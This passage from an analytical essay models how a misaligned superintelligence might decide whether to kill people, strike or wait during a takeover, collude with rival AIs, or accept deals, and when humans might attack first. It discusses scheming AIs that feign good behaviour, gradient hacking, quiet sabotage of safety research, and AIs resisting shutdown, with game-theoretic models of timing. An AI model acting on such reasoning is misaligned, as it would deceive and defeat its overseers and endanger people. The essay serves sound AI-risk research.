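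Killing most people would not remove the need for monitoring. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND pointed out in Scientific American in 2025 that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI that feared any surviving humans would have to find the rest. An AI that feared only a rival superintelligence could stop much sooner, because scattered survivors can't run a chip factory. Security is therefore a reason to destroy armies and industry, and to kill a great many people if that is the easiest way to do it, but a weaker reason to kill everyone.

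Takeoff speed also affects how dangerous a second superintelligence would be. Suppose people finish it a year after the first, and it starts from the same level and grows at the same rate. The first AI will be about 4,000 times as powerful as the second if power doubles every month, but only twice as powerful if power doubles every year. A rival is therefore a much greater threat in a slow takeoff, which supports the link between slow takeoffs and killing. But if AI soon reaches a ceiling not far above human ability, the second AI could catch up even if the first had grown very quickly, and Soares's worry about rivals would be much harder to dismiss.

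### What holds a weak AI back

The comparison so far includes only the security the AI would gain by killing people. During the contested period, killing people could also deprive the AI of workers and allies and provoke retaliation.

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone called a completely self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AIs, together with their power stations, chip factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point would destroy themselves too. Cotra thinks today's AIs clearly fall short, but that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. A 2025 RAND report similarly lists the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to pose a true extinction threat,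 according to The Sociable.

*Extinction Attacks* gives a rough timetable for an AI that attacks too early. The AI would have to take over some jobs within hours or days, such as running power stations and maintaining the electricity grid. It would have a few years to replace the rest of its supply chain, from mines to chip factories, before too many of its existing chips wore out. If it failed, it would last only those few years. Some weapons would leave it less time. Nuclear strikes on every city, for example, would cripple humanity but probably destroy most of the data centres that the AI runs on.

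In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, disagree about how long this dependence will last. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that AI will be self-sufficient within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He expects robots to spread slowly because they have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair before they can replace people in most jobs. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the robots' intelligence rather than their bodies, and that AI progress will remove it.

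They also disagree about how many workers an AI would need in the meantime. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks an AI would need tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are spread across the world. If an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't.

Even if an AI needed Lee's figure of 80 million workers, it could in principle kill the other 99 per cent of humanity. In practice this would be very hard. The AI would have to protect its workers from whatever killed everyone else, keep them fed, and make them work for the system that had just killed their families. It would also have to know whom to spare, because if it killed the wrong few thousand technicians it might never be able to replace them. Lee points out that much of the knowledge in chip factories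 exists only in the heads of people who look after particular machines, and that if all of them disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

People who survive because a weak AI needs them could still live terrible lives. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* (2026) compares a weak superintelligence's use of people to factory farming. People keep animals because they can't yet make meat and leather as cheaply without them, and an AI that couldn't build what it needed from scratch might keep people for similar reasons.

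The AI might also need people on its side. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. An AI working with a government or a company would probably lose its partner if it carried out a massacre, even one meant to kill only the partner's enemies.

An attack might also fail. *Extinction Attacks* gives the example of an engineered pathogen meant to kill billions that kills only hundreds of millions, because the AI had little chance to test it. If people realised that an AI was responsible, they would probably shut it down and search every server in the world for copies. More preparation would make the weapon more reliable but also give people more chances to discover the plan. For a weak AI, $q$ could therefore be higher than $p$, which would make killing people riskier for the AI than leaving them alone.

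The following table uses invented numbers to show how these pressures might combine. The chance of losing includes the chance that the AI breaks down for lack of workers.

| AI's position | Chance of losing if it spares people | Chance of losing if it kills them | Security gained by killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and dependent on people | 60% | 95% | −35 points |
| Slightly ahead and nearly self-sufficient | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
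| Far ahead | One in a billion | Zero at best | One part in a billion at most |

On these numbers, the motive is absent early in the contested period, peaks partway through and then almost disappears. Step 3 is therefore true for only part of the period, and how much depends on whether the AI becomes self-sufficient before or after it becomes secure. If useful robots come late, an AI might disarm every government while it still needed human workers. By the time it could do without people, it would have nothing to fear from them, so killing most of them would not make it safer at any stage.

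If robots come early, the AI can do without human workers while human armies are still dangerous to it. This is more likely in a slow takeoff, because companies might already have built the robots. Slow progress could therefore make killing more likely, since the AI would no longer need the people who threaten it. In a sudden takeoff with very few robots, the AI's need for workers would restrain it for longer.

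### Does a longer period mean more killing?

A longer contested period gives the AI more time in which killing people might become worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that this happens, perhaps because the AI obtains a new weapon or learns that people are about to shut it down. The chance that it happens at least once in $T$ years is

$1-0.9^{T}$

This comes to about 5 per cent for six months and about 41 per cent for five years. If the assumptions are right, a contested period ten times as long makes killing worthwhile about eight times as often.

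But the yearly chance of an attack probably isn't constant. If the AI's motive to kill peaks partway through the period, most of the danger falls in the years around the peak. Extra time at the beginning adds little danger, because an attack then would be suicidal for the AI. A slow takeoff is more dangerous only if it lengthens the part of the period when the AI would gain from killing.

The chance that killing becomes worthwhile may also depend on the AI's progress rather than on calendar time. Suppose the AI's power doubles ten times during the contested period, and the new abilities from each doubling bring a 5 per cent chance that killing becomes worthwhile. The total chance is then about 40 per cent, whether the ten doublings take ten months or ten years. Some likely causes, such as the skill to design a pathogen or to run a factory without human help, depend on progress, while others,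 such as elections, international crises and police investigations, depend more on calendar time. The more the causes tied to calendar time matter, the more dangerous a slow takeoff is.

The formula also assumes that the risk in each year is independent of the others, which may well be false. Perhaps there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI has values and abilities that would lead it to kill people during the contest, and a 90 per cent chance that it would never find this worthwhile. If it became clear in the first few months which was true, the total risk would stay at about 10 per cent however long the period lasted. Five peaceful years would then be good evidence that the sixth would be peaceful too.

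Finally, a fast takeoff could be more dangerous per year. An AI's explosive growth might alarm governments into desperate measures, and neither side would have much time to find an alternative to fighting. For a six-month period to be as dangerous as the five-year one, the yearly chance would have to rise from 10 per cent to about 65 per cent. That is a large increase, but nobody has good evidence about either number.

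*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* argues that the important factor is how capable an AI is when it turns against people, which is another reason not to treat takeoff speed as the cause of the danger. In a fast takeoff, an AI might rebel while only slightly stronger than humanity and have to fight with crude methods. In a slow one, developers might keep their AIs under control until the AIs were so capable that a rebellion would be over very quickly. Speed affects how long AIs spend in the dangerous middle range of capability, but the extra time matters only if a misaligned AI is in that range.

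### Whether there would be a contest at all

In his reply to Christiano, Soares said he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thinks a decisive advantage would keep any such conflict short, and he suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain one. He also said that he hadn't thought much about exactly how people would fare after a takeover, and that his post was only meant to collect basic points. But he still thinks a conflict would be one-sided. *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that superintelligences would beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players.

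*The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, offers some evidence from the board game Go. In about a year, AI went from never having beaten a human professional in a match to never losing a match against the best of them. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and was far better than any human player after three days. If AI passed through the human range as quickly in military strategy, humans and AI would be evenly matched only very briefly.

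Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a program can practise by playing itself millions of times, the rules never change, and winning doesn't require factories. An AI can't rehearse a war against humanity in the same way, and better strategy alone doesn't give it power stations or robots. The Go results are good evidence that AI can pass human ability very quickly in some skills, but much weaker evidence that an AI could become safe from human attack at the same pace.

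If Soares is right that AIs easily gain decisive leads, his argument about rivals is also weaker. An AI that could easily put itself beyond humanity's reach should be able to stop a second AI that started from far behind. A later rival would be a serious threat only if the first AI's lead were small or slow to grow, and Christiano also expects killing to be useful under those conditions.

Soares's doubt about long fights doesn't refute steps 3 and 4. He could accept that a weak AI has more reason to kill and still think no AI would stay weak for long. How long it would stay weak depends largely on takeoff speed. If power doubles every month, a developer six months ahead of its competitors has an AI 64 times as powerful as theirs. If power doubles every year, the same lead makes its AI only about 1.4 times as powerful, and so small an advantage would be unlikely to decide a war quickly.

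## When a growing AI would strike and when it would wait

An AI could have good reason to kill people throughout the contested period and never act on it. If its power is growing, an attack next year is more likely to succeed than an attack today, and it probably wouldn't get a second chance if an attack failed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies this reasoning to an AI that has learned to tamper with its own reward signal. People would shut it down if they found out, so it would have to behave well until it had a workable plan for taking over.

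Waiting makes sense only if the AI expects to still exist, with the same goals, when its chances have improved. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which concerns AIs that acquire goals of their own during training, argues that such an AI would be deceptive only if it expected the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because the AI does something to end it. The expectation doesn't have to be correct. An AI may therefore behave well for years because it wrongly believes its chance will come, or attack with no hope of winning because it wrongly believes its time is running out.

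### A choice between now and never

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that must decide whether to accept human control. The AI earns a reward $r$ in each equal time step while it is running. It values a reward one step away at $\gamma$ times the same reward now, where $\gamma$ is less than one. In each step, people shut it down permanently with probability $p$. The AI can instead confront them, in which case it loses $C$ once and removes the danger of shutdown forever.

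An AI that never confronts anyone expects a total reward of $r/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. One that confronts people immediately gives up its first reward, pays the cost and then collects every later reward. Its gain from confronting is

$\Delta = -C + \dfrac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - \dfrac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$

Saklakov's main example has a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step. A secure future is worth 99 and an insecure one about 50.25, so the AI confronts people if it would lose less than 48.75 by doing so. If each step were a month, this AI would give up to about four years of rewards to escape a yearly shutdown risk of about 11 per cent.

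A less patient AI would accept a smaller penalty to gain security by confronting people. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown per step, the largest penalty it would accept is about 3.74. With a discount factor of 0.5, it wouldn't confront people even if there were no penalty and the chance of shutdown were 50 per cent per step. It would still lose the current reward for the sake of later ones that it hardly values.

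Saklakov concludes that a sufficiently capable and far-sighted AI will choose confrontation unless strong alignment or outside institutions prevent it. This depends heavily on the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. If it could fail, and failure meant shutdown, the AI in the main example would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success even if the attempt had no other downside, because its expected payoff from obedience is about 51 per cent of the 99 it would get from success. With a 1 per cent chance of success, it would obey and accept the risk that humans might shut it down anyway.

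The model also assumes that nothing changes over time, so confrontation is either worthwhile immediately or never. During the contested period, the AI's chances would usually improve while it waits, and Saklakov acknowledges that such improvement makes the analysis more complex.

### Waiting for better odds

A simple calculation illustrates how growth affects the choice between striking and waiting. Let $q$ now stand for the AI's chance of winning if it strikes, and $h$ for the chance each year that its developers or another AI will replace it. The calculation ignores discounting and assumes that the AI gets nothing if its attack fails or it is replaced.

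If the AI strikes today, its chance of winning is $q_0$. If it waits a year, it has to survive the year, with probability $1-h$, and then wins with probability $q_1$. Waiting is better when

$\dfrac{q_1}{q_0} > \dfrac{1}{1-h}$

With a replacement risk of 10 per cent, the right-hand side is about 1.11, so the AI waits as long as its chance of winning grows by more than about 11 per cent a year. Its current chance doesn't affect the choice, so an AI with one chance in a hundred and an AI with one in ten decide the same way if their chances grow at the same rate.

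The table shows three cases with a 10 per cent replacement risk. In each, the AI's chance of winning starts at 1 per cent.

| Chance of winning | Best time to strike | Chance of lasting that long | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every month | After about 6.6 months | 94% | 94% |
| Doubles every year | After about 6.6 years | 50% | 50% |
| Grows by 5% a year | At once | – | 1% |

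Going from 1 per cent to certainty takes about 6.6 doublings, which explains the first two rows. In the third row, the AI grows too slowly to make up for the risk of being replaced. If it waited ten years, its overall chance of winning would fall from 1 per cent to a little over 0.5 per cent.

An AI whose chances of winning are improving rapidly has no reason to fight while people can still beat it, so it would remain peaceful until the end of that period and then attack. An AI whose chances are improving slowly would attack at the beginning, when it would almost certainly lose.

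These cases are extreme because the chance of winning keeps doubling until it reaches 100 per cent. More realistically, the last improvements would be the hardest to get. Suppose instead that the AI's odds of winning double, from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99 and so on, so that its chance of winning levels off as it approaches certainty. With the same replacement risk, the AI strikes when its chance of winning reaches about 99 per cent if the odds double every month, 85 per cent if they double every year, and 24 per cent if they double every five years. Under this assumption, a slower takeoff leads to attacks that people are more likely to defeat.

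Impatience has the same effect as replacement risk. If the AI values a victory next year 5 per cent less than a victory today, its chance of winning has to grow by about 17 per cent a year, rather than 11 per cent, to make waiting worthwhile.

All of this assumes that the risk of replacement builds up with calendar time. Some of it does, because a company can go bankrupt or an investigator can find incriminating evidence at any stage of AI progress. But developers also replace AIs because they have built better ones, and that happens sooner when progress is faster. If each doubling of the AI's chance of success brought a 10 per cent risk of replacement, the AI would have a 50 per cent chance of lasting 6.6 doublings whether they took months or years, so takeoff speed would not affect its decision.

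### What could replace an AI

Nobody has measured replacement risk, but *Can the AI afford to wait?* considers where it might come from and suggests that the greatest danger to a scheming AI may be its own training. If an AI performs well in order to hide its goal, training puts no particular pressure on it to change or preserve that goal, so the goal could drift as a side effect of other changes.

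The AI might try to protect its goal by manipulating its own training, which researchers call *gradient hacking*. This seems very difficult, but if an AI learns to do it before it can attempt a takeover, training no longer gives it a reason to hurry.

Developers might also abandon a model because a competitor has a better one or the company changes its plans. The essay's guess is that such events are less likely in any given year than a change of goal during training, but an AI can do less to prevent them. These events may limit how long even a very secure AI would wait for the last few percentage points.

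Replacement need not be a total loss for an AI. If it has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced each year, but its successor would achieve 80 per cent of what it values, a year of waiting reduces what it hopes to gain by 10 per cent, the same as in the table. If the successor's goals were completely different, the AI's chance of winning would have to double every year for waiting to break even.

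AI progress comes largely through new models, which complicates how takeoff speed affects an AI's choice to strike or wait. The field might become twice as capable every month while each model stays much the same until its developers retire it. A model gains little from that progress if its successors have other goals, but if they share its goals, it can wait for them even if it expects to be retired very soon.

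Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) gives a fictional example in which a company has a misaligned model called CoCo-Q in March 2028 and deploys a more capable successor in December. If CoCo-Q's chance of taking over began at 1 per cent and doubled every month, it would be almost certain to succeed after seven months. If the chance doubled every year, it would still be below 2 per cent when the successor arrived.

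In the story, CoCo-Q never attempts a takeover. It finds security flaws in its data centre, but none offers a way to win that is worth the risk of being caught. Instead, it quietly sabotages safety research, and its successor eventually takes over. A weak AI can do lasting damage this way without an open attack, provided its successor has similar goals.

Redwood Research doubts that this would usually benefit the weaker AI. Two misaligned AIs might have quite different goals, especially if the company changed its training data between them. The first could try to shape the second's goals, but it would have to do so secretly, and the company had already failed to give an AI the goals it wanted while working openly. The first AI could also hope that a victorious successor would reward it for its help, but it can't negotiate with an AI that doesn't exist yet.

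Weak AIs may also time their attempts badly. In the comments on *Can the AI afford to wait?*, one commenter expects some of them to break out too early and others to wait too long. Another replies that any system with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably reason quite well. Both may be right, in which case reckless attempts would come mostly from AIs that had little chance of winning. In a slow takeoff, people would live alongside such AIs for more years, so there would be more opportunities for one of them to misjudge its position.

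An AI that attacked early, while it still depended on human workers, would have more to gain from escaping its developers' control or taking over the company that runs it than from trying to kill everyone, no matter how soon it expected to be replaced. Its attack might still cause deaths it had not planned.

### Rival AIs

Sotala gives another reason why an AI might act before it has a decisive lead. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer either one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each should therefore act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

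Such an AI might only want enough independence to survive a takeover attempt by a stronger AI, rather than to take over the world itself. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned systems of modest ability. Each system suspects that a better one exists elsewhere and turns on people despite poor odds. People eventually contain these systems, but only after catastrophic damage.

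A simple model from online discussions of AI risk expresses the same point in numbers. It divides an AI's chance of defeating humanity by the number of AIs that would then fight over the result, assuming they are equally strong. Both quantities grow over time, so whether the AI strikes or waits depends on which grows faster.

Suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, while the number of AIs starts at one and grows by 50 per cent a year. The AI does best by waiting about 6.6 years, until it is sure of defeating humanity. By then there are about fifteen AIs, so its chance of ending up in control is about 7 per cent. If its chance of defeating humanity doubled every month instead, few rivals would have time to appear, and its chance of ending up in control would be about 80 per cent.

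If the two yearly growth rates are reversed, so that the AI's chance of defeating humanity grows by 50 per cent a year and the number of AIs doubles, its chance of ending up in control falls by a quarter each year. The AI should then strike immediately, even if its initial chance of winning is one in a million. The weakest and slowest-growing AIs would attack first. People would see a series of failed attempts, and their defences would probably improve after each one.

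Competition also favours quick plans over reliable ones. In the first case, a plan that was ready after two years and had a 50 per cent chance of defeating humanity would give the AI about a 22 per cent chance of ending up in control, three times its chance if it waited for a plan that was certain to work.

These results depend on how quickly rival AIs appear and how much of a threat they pose. If powerful AIs require enormous data centres that few organisations can afford, their number may grow slowly. An early AI might also slow its rivals by sabotaging their developers, or by provoking a public scare that halted work on new systems. In a fast takeoff, an AI with a head start would have less to fear from newcomers.

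The model also assumes that the AIs' goals are completely opposed, so that only one of them can get what it wants. This is more extreme than it needs to be, because two AIs that wanted to use the galaxy's resources for different purposes could divide the galaxy. If fifteen equal AIs fought, each would have one chance in fifteen of winning whatever the war left intact, so each would do better to take a fifteenth of everything without a war.

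The AIs would have to trust one another, though. Suppose that two AIs each have a 50 per cent chance of winning in the end if both wait. If only one strikes, its chance rises to 51 per cent and the other's falls to 10. If both strike, each has a 20 per cent chance. Each does better by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and end up with 20 per cent instead of 50. But an AI gains only one percentage point by betraying a partner that waits, so even a small penalty would remove the temptation. AIs might also be able to confirm each other's promises by inspecting each other's workings, which people can't do, but nobody knows whether this would be reliable.

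Cooperation among AIs would not necessarily help people. A group of AIs that shared knowledge could grow faster than new rivals appeared, and would then have reason to wait until it was strong enough to win. Rivalry could be better for humanity, because AIs would have reason to expose each other's plans. If one came close to winning, all the others would have a reason to help people stop it.

### When an AI has something to lose

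In the cases so far, the AI gets nothing unless it wins, so attacking is rational even with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, makes a similar point about AIs that have no legitimate way to pursue their goals: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

Suppose instead that an AI can expect a benefit worth 2 per cent of total victory if it never attacks. It would keep this benefit even if its developers replaced it, but lose it if it attacked and failed. The slow-growing AI in the table then has no reason to strike now, because its chance of winning is only 1 per cent. At 5 per cent growth a year, that chance would take about fourteen years to exceed 2 per cent. By then there would be a 78 per cent chance that something had replaced the AI.

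The same offer does almost nothing to stop an AI whose chance of winning doubles every year, because it could pass the 2 per cent mark in a year and would have waited much longer anyway. Once it was certain to win, peace would have to be worth as much to it as victory to deter an attack. A payoff for peace therefore prevents early, doomed attacks much more easily than late, successful ones. It also does little to deter an AI that expects to lose the payoff when its developers retire it.

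Some AIs might have peaceful options even if no one offers them a special deal. Another commenter under *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that a takeover shouldn't be the default plan for an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined. It could trade with people, persuade them to grant it legal rights, or publish arguments for its values that might outlast it. A comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar argument about stronger AIs. As an AI grows stronger, taking over may become easier, but the advantage over a compromise may shrink if the AI could get most of what it wanted by negotiation. The section on settlements discusses whether such an agreement could last.

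How much risk an AI would take also depends on what it wants. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses systems that care about things like the reward for their current actions. Many of these systems could be satisfied with few resources, and separate copies generally wouldn't share a goal. They would have much less reason to risk everything for control of the world, although Redwood Research still expects them to be extremely dangerous if they become vastly more capable than people.

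Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calculates how much this could matter. It compares AIs that have a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. A *risk-neutral* AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, so people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it peaceful. A *risk-averse* AI values each extra unit of resources less than the last. Forethought's main example has the utility function

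$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1. If it puts a 51 per cent probability on people keeping their promise, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it prefer cooperation to an even chance at the universe. Spread over time, this comes to about ten cents a day.

An AI with the same utility function and the same trust in people, but only a 1 per cent chance of winning, would accept even less, about $2. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of winning would want about 2 per cent of the universe. The offer needed to prevent an attack that is very likely to fail could therefore be tiny or enormous, depending on the AI's attitude to risk.

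The $394 example describes an extremely cautious AI, but Forethought finds that paying a much bolder one could also be affordable. If the 0.01 in the formula is made 10,000 times smaller, the AI is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million. That is still a small fraction of what such a capable AI's labour would be worth.

Offering payment works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. If it is 99 per cent sure of winning and 51 per cent sure of being paid, no amount of money will change its mind. Payment is therefore more useful early in the contested period, before the AI is confident of winning.

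Forethought's figures describe AIs that people might be able to train, but nobody has shown that the next dangerous AI would be like them. Forethought thinks there is a reasonable chance of training AIs to be risk-averse, because risk aversion is a broad target and developers can easily check whether an AI's choices fit it. But too much risk aversion would cause other problems. An AI that cared only about certainty might steal $10 if it was almost sure to get away with it, rather than accept a 51 per cent chance of $394.

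### Deals with AIs that expect replacement

An AI that can't win and expects its developers to replace it might accept a deal with humans because its other options are so poor. Redwood Research focuses on misaligned AIs with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. People could reward such an AI if it reveals that it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research, reports security flaws and helps make its successors safe.

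Since AIs can't own property or enforce contracts, Redwood Research suggests donating the payment to a foundation that would represent the AI's interests. The foundation would release part of the money when people could confirm that the AI had done what it promised. It would probably keep most of the money invested until better tools could show whether the AI had been honest. The AI could then benefit even after it was retired, which is essential if fear of replacement might drive it to attack.

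Even a risk-neutral AI might agree to a deal. Suppose that without one, people have a 49 per cent chance of controlling the future, the early AI has 1 per cent, and a later AI has 50 per cent. If the early AI's help reduced the later one's chance to 40 per cent, people could promise the early AI 2 per cent of the future and keep 58 per cent. Both would be better off. The later AI would lose, but it doesn't exist yet and can't make a competing offer.

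*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more cautious about the potential gains. A company can't promise a share of the future on behalf of humanity, and the AI may want something people find abhorrent. Its author is less than 80 per cent confident that there will be a large and clearly recognisable range of terms both sides would accept.

The AI also has to believe the offer. Developers can plant false beliefs in an AI or invent a situation to test it, so an apparent deal might be a trap to make it confess. Even if the AI received money, people could easily take it back. The essay suggests making payments that the AI can use immediately and people can't reverse, and buying things that people can check at once, such as evidence of misalignment. A promise never to attempt a takeover is much harder to check, so deals may be better at exposing dangerous AIs than at making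 them peaceful.

A little evidence suggests that current AIs respond to offers. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. Some versions of the offer included up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. Claude accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But the money had no more effect than a promise to pass the model's objections to Fish. The experiment supports the idea that an AI may behave better when it has an acceptable alternative, but it doesn't show that payment would stop an AI that could try to take over the world instead.

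Offers could even encourage the behaviour they are meant to reveal. If developers paid for evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme to have evidence to sell. Developers might also retrain an AI that confessed honestly, or keep it out of use, so the payment would have to be large enough to make up for that loss.

A slow takeoff would give people time to test such offers on several generations of AI and build a record of keeping their promises. A very fast one might leave almost no time in which a deal is both necessary and possible. One version of an AI could be weak enough to control without a deal, and the next too powerful to want anything its developers could offer.

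## When humans would have reason to attack first

People could attack a dangerous AI while they can still win, instead of offering it a deal. The attack could range from cutting off a data centre's electricity to bombing it. An AI deciding whether to strike or wait has to guess how likely people are to attack.

Nobody has fought a war against an AI, so most of the relevant theory is about states. A particular focus is declining powers, which may choose to fight because they expect their position to get worse. In a takeoff, humanity would be the declining side.

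### Why both sides would usually rather settle

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that rational states therefore nearly always have a settlement available that both prefer to fighting. In the *bargaining model of war*, each side compares its share under a settlement with what it can expect from a war, in which the winner takes everything the fighting leaves intact.

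Goldstein illustrates this with two parties, which can stand for an AI and humanity. If the AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent of the original total. It prefers war only if peace would leave it with less. If its chance of winning is 30 per cent, the AI can expect 24 per cent from a war and humanity 56 per cent. War would destroy the remaining 20 per cent, so both can do better by keeping the peace and sharing it than by fighting.

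Robert Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two sides fighting over something indivisible, as control of the world might seem to be, would do better to draw lots for it. A draw that gave the AI a 30 per cent chance would leave each side as likely to win as in a war, and would destroy nothing. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Powell compares the draw to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if it is binding.

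Bargaining can also fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI and humanity each think they have a 70 per cent chance, both expect 56 per cent from a war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, there are no earlier wars to learn from, and chemical or biological weapons may do nothing to a machine. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many assume that AIs will always be docile. They might then attack too readily, or see no danger and never attack.

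Better information wouldn't necessarily prevent a war. Powell points out that Britain became more certain during 1939 that Hitler wanted more than it would concede, and this made war more likely. If better tests showed that an AI would never be content with a share of the world, people would have more reason to fight it.

### Why a declining side may fight now

Even if both sides agree on their odds of winning a war, a settlement can fail because those odds are changing. A rising power can offer its rival a generous share today and demand better terms once it is stronger. The declining side foresees this and may prefer to fight while it has a good chance of winning. The rising side would like to promise restraint, but it faces a commitment problem, because nothing would hold it to the promise.

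Powell shows how large, rapid shifts in power cause war. Let $p_0$ be the AI's chance of winning a war now, $p_1$ its chance one period later, and $d$ the share of all resources that war would destroy. Both sides value a benefit one period away at $\delta$ times the same benefit now, where $\delta < 1$. If humans fight now, they can expect $(1-p_0)(1-d)$ of the total value of present and future resources.

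If they keep the peace, they can have at most everything in the current period and whatever the AI will leave them afterwards. The AI will then accept no less than $p_1(1-d)$, because it could get that much by fighting. From today's point of view, people can therefore hope for at most $1-\delta p_1(1-d)$. They do better by fighting now if

$\delta p_1-p_0 > \dfrac{d}{1-d}$

The left-hand side measures how much the AI's position improves, and the right-hand side measures what war would waste. If war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, the right-hand side is 0.25.

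Powell's condition compares one period with the next, which might suggest that a gradual rise is safe. Colin Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analysed shifts that take any number of periods and found that slow ones can also cause war if they persist. The reasoning is the same. If the AI's chance of winning will be $p_n$ after $n$ periods, people know that it will then insist on at least $p_n(1-d)$, however generous it is until then. They have reason to fight now if

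$\delta^n p_n-p_0 > \dfrac{d}{1-d}$

The following table assumes that the AI starts with one chance in three of winning, that war destroys 20 per cent of all resources, and that $\delta$ is 0.96.

| Periods over which the AI's power grows | Chance of winning it must reach to cause war | Growth in that chance per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 82% |
| 4 | 69% | 20% |
| 8 | 81% | 12% |
| 12 | 95% | 9% |

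Growth of 9 per cent per period would be far too little to cause war if it stopped after one period. If it continues for twelve periods, people can see that they will eventually have almost no bargaining power, and a year or two of good terms won't make up for that.

Speed can still matter. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises by 85 per cent in total, from 33 to 62 per cent. If this happens in one period, people can expect 53.3 per cent of the total value by fighting now and at most 52.6 per cent by keeping the peace, so they fight. If the same rise takes ten periods, a settlement is possible, because peace could be worth up to 67 per cent to people. They could keep nearly everything for several periods before the AI could demand much.

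Those good early years count for less if people care about the distant future almost as much as the present. As $\delta$ approaches one, the condition becomes

$p_n-p_0 > \dfrac{d}{1-d}$

and the number of periods no longer matters. Powell derives the same threshold for a single shift between very patient states. If war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, they fight over any shift of more than 25 percentage points, whether it takes a year or a century.

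People usually care less about distant benefits, but economic growth offsets this by making more resources available later. If total resources grow by about 4 per cent a year, growth cancels out a 4 per cent annual discount, and people should act as though they were perfectly patient. An economy transformed by AI might grow much faster. Most of the resources the two sides were competing for would then come in the future, when the AI was strong.

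Krainin also found that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. Suppose everyone expects the AI's chance of winning to stay at one in three for twenty years and then jump to certainty. People lose nothing by waiting nineteen years, and they enjoy peace in the meantime. Their best plan is to attack just before the jump, which works only if they know when the jump is coming.

### Concessions that make the AI stronger

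In these examples, the AI grows stronger whatever the two sides agree to. But people might also make it stronger by agreeing to its demands. Goldstein mentions that the two sides would likely dispute whether an AI may improve itself and whether people keep an off-switch. A compromise that allowed some self-improvement would still shift power towards the AI, which could then ask for more.

People might give in to the first such demand even if they could see where it led. In a model by Fearon that Powell describes, the two sides never fight as long as each concession only slightly increases the power of the side that receives it. The stronger party always asks for just enough to leave its opponent indifferent between giving in and fighting. If the model applied to AI, people could lose most of what they had without a fight.

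The result changes if one concession brings a sudden jump in power, as when an army gains a mountain pass. Powell finds that, when war destroys a fixed share $d$ of all resources, the jump has to be at least $d/(1-d)$ to make war certain, or 25 percentage points at the usual figure of 20 per cent. An AI might make such a jump by gaining control of robot factories that let it manage without human workers. People who had tolerated many smaller concessions might fight over that one.

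Goldstein cites Fearon's result to argue that sudden improvements in AI would be among the most dangerous. That seems right for power gained through concessions. But when power grows regardless of concessions, a smooth rise can also cause war if it is large enough, according to Krainin's work. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) finds in a related model that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. On that view, a small chance of an abrupt takeoff might be more likely to provoke an attack than steady progress that everyone expects.

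### What the model implies for a takeoff

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a large shift in power between AI and humanity. More data and computing power have improved AI systems predictably over many orders of magnitude, and companies have a financial incentive to keep adding both. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AIs that help build better AIs could also speed up progress.

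If an AI's chance of victory rose from one in three to certainty, the increase would be 67 percentage points, well above the 25-point threshold. People who discounted the future by 4 per cent a year would have reason to attack at the start as long as the rise took no more than about 13 years. On these assumptions, humans would have a motive for a preventive attack whether takeoff took ten months or ten years. Speed matters more when war is more destructive, as the following table shows.

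| Share of resources that war would destroy | Longest takeoff that gives people reason to attack at the start |
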